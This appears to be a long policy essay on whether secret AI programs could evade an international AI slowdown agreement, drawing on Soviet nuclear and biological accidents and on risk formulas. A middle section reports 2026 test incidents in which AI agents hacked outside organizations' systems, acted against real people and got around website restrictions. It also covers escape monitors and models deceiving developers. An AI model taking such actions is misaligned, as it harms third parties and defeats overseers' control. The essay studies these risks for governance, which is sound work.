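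The second missed warning is harder to blame on secrecy. In late 1983, engineers measured the effect of the graphite while starting up new reactors, including Chornobyl NPP's Unit 4, which later exploded. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised restrictions and design changes, but neither followed. According to the IAEA, people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

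The explosion and fire killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months. In 2005, a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would die of cancers caused by the radiation. Estimates for all of Europe reach the tens of thousands and depend mostly on how harmful one thinks very small doses are.

Pressure to produce electricity is an obvious rival explanation. Yusov and colleagues found that Soviet plants routinely put output targets ahead of safety rules, and the Soviet inquiry described bonuses and penalties that encouraged staff to keep reactors running. Regulation was also weak. The state committee that supervised nuclear safety was only three years old and was part of the same government structure that built the plants and sold the power.

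An independent review would surely have exposed Chernobyl's design flaws, as the IAEA judged, but Soviet engineers had already found most of them. Nobody outside the industry had both the information and the authority to force it to fix them. The main improvements were announced less than seven weeks after the accident, so the remedies were clearly not hard to find.

Outsiders did help afterward. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and didn't mention the flaw in the rods. Foreign analysts couldn't reproduce the power surge from the Soviet account, so they looked for another cause, and some publicly suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect the following year.

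An open industry can miss warnings too. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The manufacturer didn't clearly warn its other customers. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted. But the investigation was public, and within the year American power companies had set up an organization to share operating experience, whereas Soviet plants were still running with the Leningrad flaw a decade later.

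In the four cases, secrecy mattered most after something had gone wrong. It delayed treatment in Sverdlovsk, and after Leningrad it left other sites exposed to the same failure. The argument that secrecy caused the initial failure is convincing only for Oak Ridge.

### Could fear of exposure make a program careful?

Hiding a program gives people one reason to be more careful, because an accident could reveal it, so secrecy doesn't have to make them reckless. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program had no publicly known accident on the scale of Kyshtym, and it stored the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults.

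Sverdlovsk suggests that the incentive to avoid accidents is weaker than it looks, because a state that can escape the consequences of an accident by lying has less to fear from one. The United States publicly raised the outbreak with the Soviet government in 1980, but the weapons program continued for more than a decade. According to Alibek, the government responded by moving production to Stepnogorsk, where outsiders were less likely to notice it.

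Fear of exposure also mostly motivates a hidden AI program to prevent accidents that outsiders would notice. The program would take great care to keep its models from contacting the outside world. It might disconnect its computers from the internet, which would improve both secrecy and safety. This would be harder for a program that trained one model across many small sites, because the sites would have to communicate. Disconnecting would also do nothing about a model that had learned to deceive its developers. The deception might leave no trace outside the building until the developers relied on the model for something important.

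### Safety practices a hidden team could copy

Developers and researchers publish much of their safety work, and a hidden team could use it for free. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives away software for running tests and for studying what AI agents did during them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for checking a model's alignment.

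Companies also publicly describe some of their defenses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. A competent hidden team could build something similar.

The table compares what such a team could copy with what it would still lack.

| Safety practice | What a hidden team could copy | What it would still lack |
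|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous behavior | Published tests and free software | Testers who don't work for the program |
| Containing models | Designs for sealed test environments and monitors | Outsiders who notice when a model gets out |
| Incident reports | Reports from open developers | A safe way to warn the people it has harmed |
| Whistleblowing | An internal complaints office | A regulator or journalist its staff could go to |
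| Safety research | Published papers | Outside researchers who can examine its models |

Copying other developers' safety practices would work best while the hidden program was behind the open frontier, because those developers would already have met the same problems. If the program got ahead, it would face problems that nobody had written about. Other developers also couldn't learn from the hidden program's accidents, even though it could learn from theirs.

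Independent review is the hardest thing for a hidden program to reproduce. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act against its interests, and they published the report with a review by METR. For a later report, Anthropic planned to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version and ask whether the removals were appropriate. A hidden program could have its own staff review its work, and they might be very good at it, but they would answer to the same leaders as everyone else, much as the Soviet regulator did.

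### What scrutiny found in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had taken unauthorized actions during tests. The disclosures show how one finding can lead to another.

1. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
2. Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.
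3. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January.
4. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, as it reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company with a large safety staff. A hidden program could have read OpenAI's disclosure and run the first search, but it would have had no outside evaluator to prepare records for.

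However, outsiders also helped cause these accidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. A program that kept its machines physically disconnected would have avoided all four.

AISI also had an accident. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Most came from Anthropic's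 Claude Mythos 5 and two came from an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

A good security team inside a hidden program might have noticed the same data transfers, since it would watch outgoing traffic closely, but it would have trouble matching the follow-up. In September AISI ran simulations with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it misbehaved in a similar way more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October the institute published an investigation, available to developers everywhere, into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, with broader lessons about how models behave and how people can oversee them. An institute that tests several companies' models is well placed to discover whether a problem affects one model or many.

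Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) is weaker evidence for the value of outside scrutiny, because the company found the problems itself and a careful hidden team could have done the same. The report covers less serious cases, in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on real websites, sometimes by getting around a restriction. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal effects on the outside world.

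Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A hidden team could cut off web access just as quickly, but it couldn't warn an agency about a weakness in its website without raising questions about how it knew. Like the doctors in Sverdlovsk, the agency would have to deal with the consequences of something nobody had told it about.

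### Legal companies keep secrets too

A hidden program should be compared with the AI industry as it is, which is also partly secret. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Acharya and Delaney warned that the public, policymakers and outside auditors could not see the dangers of companies' most advanced internal models.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt anyone can release them safely. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

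Competition can also make legal developers less careful, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes. A hidden program has no customers waiting for its next product, so it might face less of this pressure, but a government that thought its rivals were also cheating would pressure it to hurry.

Still, outsiders know a fair amount about what these companies keep to themselves. Anthropic revealed in a published risk report that it was making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In September a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said publicly that more senior employees worried more, and that existing methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills.

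These people may have risked their jobs or broken confidentiality agreements. Someone in a government's covert program who did the same would be exposing a treaty violation and might go to prison, as Vanunu did. Worried researchers in such a program would probably tell their superiors first, and most of these researchers would have no one else to tell if their superiors didn't listen.

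## Whether a slower hidden program is a smaller danger

An agreement could slow a covert program by many years and still leave the world worse off, if the program were dangerous enough when it finally succeeded. Four probabilities determine whether the agreement helps overall:

- p is the risk of catastrophe if nobody restricts AI.
- c is the risk from the declared developers under an agreement.
- q is the chance that a hidden program reaches a dangerous capability before anyone stops it.
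- h is the risk of catastrophe if it does.

With an agreement in force, a hidden program gets there first with probability q, and the risk is then h. Otherwise only the declared developers get there, and the risk is c. The agreement therefore lowers the total risk if

qh + (1 − q)c < p

Suppose p is 20%, c is 5% and h is 60%. If the hidden program's chance of success, q, is 10%, the total risk is 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%, about half the risk with no agreement. If q is 40%, the total is 27%, so the agreement increases the risk. The break-even value of q is (p − c)/(h − c), which is 15/55, or about 27%. Below that, the agreement reduces the risk even though a successful hidden program is three times as dangerous as open development.

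The table shows the break-even value of q for other assumptions, with p still at 20%.

| Risk from declared developers (c) | Hidden program's risk (h) is 40% | h is 60% | h is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 32% | 21% |
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 15% | 20% | 11% | 7% |

The break-even point is more sensitive to c, the figure for the agreement's declared developers, than to h. Raising c from 5% to 15% lowers the break-even point from 27% to 11%, while raising h from 60% to 90% lowers it only to 18%. If c reached 20%, the agreement would be useless even if nobody cheated.

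The break-even point also depends on the starting risk. If p were only 10%, with c at 5% and h at 60%, it would be 9%. Gan uses a much more pessimistic example from the AI Futures Project, in which unrestricted development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule that capped each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, would cut this to about 40%. On those figures, the rule would be worth having as long as q was below 58%, even if a successful hidden program were certain to cause a catastrophe. So the more dangerous someone thinks unrestricted development is, the more cheating they can accept before they should expect restrictions to backfire.

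### Turning delay into a lower chance of success

The slowdown factor doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects q because a slower program has to stay hidden for longer. Suppose a government is certain to try, and other countries have a 10% chance each year of finding and stopping its program. Then q would fall below 27% only if the program needed more than 12 years to finish. If the chance that any government tried were only 50%, six years would be enough.

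With a 2% chance of discovery each year, the corresponding times are about 64 and 30 years. A long delay therefore helps much less if nobody is looking. The exception is a program so slow that the declared developers finish their safety work and build a well-tested superintelligence first.

The formula also leaves out harm that a hidden program could do before it succeeds. If the declared developers found out, or wrongly believed, that a rival was about to overtake them, they might drop their own precautions to stay ahead.

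### One co-author's odds

The *Plan A* co-author who estimated how much research would leak personally estimates about a 20% chance that a covert program overtakes the deal or is on track to. A colleague estimates a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously declines within ten years.

The 50% estimate is believable given the record of arms control. Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The co-author thinks a collapse would turn out slightly better than a covert program's success, by a factor of about 1.3. But a collapse is much more likely, so it is the bigger danger overall.

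The co-author then estimates the chance of a "great future" under three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown that follows the scenario's path | 95% |
| A ten-year slowdown that relies on strict compute limits, with no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The 95% describes a slowdown that goes according to plan, so it is compatible with a 50% chance that the deal collapses. In a pessimistic calculation, the deal collapses half the time, a covert program wins another 20% of the time, and neither outcome leads to a great future. The chance of a great future is then 0.3 × 95%, or about 29%, which is still better than the 20% without restrictions. If the 50% for the cruder slowdown also assumes that the deal holds, the same calculation gives only 15%. On these numbers, a badly designed restriction could be worse than none, as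 the co-author also says.

Kokotajlo, another co-author, gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under *Plan A*, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. That figure presumably includes hidden programs and broken deals, so it should be compared with p, not used as c. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people, so p would be above 50%. The 15% is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of collapse unless most collapses stop short of total catastrophe.

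All these figures are guesses by people who designed the plan. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it is still substantially uncertain about covert programs and thinks more work could easily improve its analysis.

### Ahead of whom?

A covert program can be dangerous even if nobody loses control of its AI, because a system that obeyed its owners perfectly could still help a cheating government dominate other countries. How much power the system would give that government depends on what everybody else has.

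Suppose that in 2038 a cheater's hidden program builds an AI as good as the best human experts. In the *Plan A* scenario, declared developers have had such systems since the mid-2030s and offer them to the whole world. The cheater would have spent nine years building something it could already use legally, and would gain an advantage only by going further. If the agreement had instead stopped all progress in 2029, the cheater would be the only one with such an AI.

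One of the scenario's authors raised this problem in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, after a reader proposed destroying many of the existing chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them. In the author's hypothetical version of 2040, people have learned to live with fewer computers, and talks on how to restart AI safely are making no progress. Meanwhile, a program with 100,000 hidden chips has improved its methods 10- to 100-fold since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research and might have superintelligence a few years after that. The author didn't think the outcome was obvious. The group still considers a complete halt a serious option that might be better than *Plan A*.

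The reader replied that hidden programs would be rarer and weaker after a dismantling:

- Governments that had just blown up their own chip industry would be too frightened of AI to start one, and nobody else could hide 100,000 chips.
- Spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering a program, and other countries would then very likely bomb it.
- Most of its chips would probably break after about five years, and it couldn't buy more.
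- Even a very capable AI would need robots, factories and more chips before it could defeat anyone, and in a world without advanced robots other countries would notice a build-up.

The last point is the strongest. Under *Plan A*, a cheater with a better AI could try to seize a few percent of the huge declared data centers and connect that AI to existing robots and drones. After a dismantling, there would be much less to seize. The reader admitted that this wouldn't help against an AI that could build an invincible army in a basement.

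Even with a 70% chance of detection, q would be slightly above the 27% in the first example if a government were certain to try. The case for a halt therefore also depends on governments being unlikely to try. The point about worn-out chips is probably too optimistic, since the failure rates in Meta's training records suggest that more than half the chips would still work after five years.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that letting declared developers add chips gives cheaters a different opening. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

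A government could then cheat inside a data center inspectors already knew about. It would only have to deceive them for a few days, and it could immediately use any published methods the agreement had banned. A small hidden site would matter less, but the declared sites would become much more dangerous.

Forethought doubts that the two countries would destroy their data centers if either broke the deal. A government that caught its rival cheating would know that it was about to lose its own data centers too, and might prefer to race.

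Forethought would therefore start by freezing the number of chips and letting methods improve slowly. It accepts that better methods are more likely than chips to reach hidden programs. Developers could reduce this risk by choosing methods that work only at large scale, or by designing software that runs badly on other people's chips. If this approach seemed too risky, governments could allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to persuade owners to destroy data centers already built.

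Scher and colleagues take a middle position: they would stop large training runs but leave the chips in place. They acknowledge that a country openly breaking their treaty could move quickly because it would already have the hardware. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips because today's AI models are useful, and they expect strong inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough.

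Supporters of *Plan A* answer that if a deal collapsed after three years of careful progress, better AI systems would already have done a lot of safety research, whereas a complete halt of the same length would have given people time but little help from AI. Dismantling would make up for some of this, because everyone would still be years away from racing again if the deal collapsed.

### Would a frightened government cheat?

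Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them, while an uncontrolled AI would threaten its developer as much as anyone else. A government that understood this might not want to cheat.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or pause. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing is in each one's interest. If they care more about being beaten, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In one case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races for a small chance of overtaking it. This outcome looks most like covert cheating, although the model doesn't include hiding.

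A simpler calculation shows how much the decision to cheat depends on the government's estimate of the risk. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a pause that both sides respect be worth 0.5, and a catastrophe be worth −C. Suppose a secret program would certainly win unless it ended in catastrophe. If the government puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 if C is below about 2.3. If it thinks the risk is only 5%, it will cheat unless it considers catastrophe at least nine times as bad as victory is good. If it thinks the risk is 60%, it won't cheat, because cheating is worth less than 0.4.

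So the governments that cheat will tend to be those that underestimate the danger. Fear lowers the number of hidden programs but may raise the average risk from the ones that remain. In most cases, the total risk still falls. If fear cut q from 27% to 9% and raised h from 60% to 80%, the total risk in the first example would fall from 20% to about 12%.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers a mutual pause and would cheat only if it believed the other was cheating. They say people mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Suppose a mutual pause is worth 4 to a government, cheating alone 3, a mutual race 1 and pausing while the other side cheats 0. The government should then pause whenever it thinks the other side is more than 50%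 likely to comply. Inspection can be imperfect as long as it keeps trust above that level. But if cheating alone were worth 5, the government would do better by cheating however much it trusted the other side.

A participant in the *Plan A* discussion objected that fear doesn't remove the motive to cheat. In models with two players, each country gains power from an AI slightly stronger than would be best for both. If they become more afraid of AI, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still want to exceed it a little. Whether they keep to the limit depends instead on openness, collusion or a sense of honor. The defender of dismantling answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

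The objection is convincing if danger rises gradually, because the cheater then keeps all the extra power while sharing a small extra risk with everybody else. It is weaker if danger jumps at some level of capability, since a government that feared the jump would have reason to stay well below it. Nobody knows where such a jump would come, though, so a confident government might persuade itself that one more step was safe. Kokotajlo notes that a superintelligent AI could also help leaders crush their opponents at home; some leaders would find that very tempting.

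In Gan's model, both countries gain from a pause, but each still has a reason to advance in secret. The pause therefore lasts only as long as its value exceeds the cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. As chips accumulate, a cheater could catch up faster and its rival would have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the first day. *Plan A*'s pause at the level of top experts is meant to last five years.

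Rivals would have longer to respond to a program with a small hidden stock of chips than to the whole country in Gan's model. The model still gives some support to freezing the number of chips, because a freeze would stop the response time from shrinking.

### Changing the odds through the rules

Negotiators can write rules that change q, h and c, though they can't choose how dangerous AI is. A low compute threshold, for example, is easier to break in secret, but breaking it doesn't immediately produce a dangerous AI. If dangerous systems take 10²⁷ FLOP and the ban starts at 10²⁴, a program that trains just above the threshold uses only about a thousandth of the compute it needs. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, this margin lasts about six years. If the agreement slowed that to 1.3 times a year, the margin would last about 26 years. This is why Scher and colleagues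 would ban research as well as large training runs.

Which work remains legal affects how many people want to cheat. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep running today's models and allows narrow uses such as self-driving cars, so fewer companies and researchers would have to choose between going underground and giving up their work. *Plan A* goes further and raises the capability limit for everyone at the same rate. Cheaters would have less to gain, but regulators would have to judge correctly which new systems were safe, and do so for years and across many companies. If they judged badly, c would rise.

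Protecting people who disclose a covert program makes others more likely to discover it in time. An agreement could also promise milder treatment to a government that reported its own program and asked for help. If the only possible response is bombing, leaders whose AI is getting out of control have a strong reason to keep quiet, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax release in Sverdlovsk.

Leniency would weaken deterrence, so it might make cheating more common. Suppose it also reduced h from 60% to 40% because governments asked for help sooner. If q started at 10% and c was 5%, leniency would lower the total risk as long as q stayed below about 16%.

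The design of an agreement also changes how much the first cheater can gain. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state will defect if it values its improved chance of winning more than it fears the added risk of catastrophe. Either side could suddenly quit an agreement based on verification, but quitting first would bring little advantage if the other side could restart just as suddenly. The ability to restart helps only if the cheating is noticed, so a covert program could still gain a long head start.

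How researchers use the delay may matter more than its length. The co-author who estimated the odds of a great future thinks a well-used slowdown of five years could reduce risk more than ten years spent at a low level of capability. If people had paused before the transformer was invented, for example, they might have had to discard much of their safety research afterward. The co-author would spend the time studying the kinds of AI that are actually dangerous and using designs that are safer but less efficient.

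Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A risk of 20% would then fall to roughly 8% after one year and 3% after two. Gan also finds that if both countries commit to extra safety research and can verify it, the pause in the main example lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less attractive.

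Scher and colleagues are much less confident of quick progress. They expect alignment to be hard and take decades, partly because researchers would get only one chance to test their methods on an AI that could take over. If they are right, a short delay would leave c close to p. With p at 20%, c at 19% and h at 60%, the agreement would do harm if a hidden program had even a 3% chance of success.
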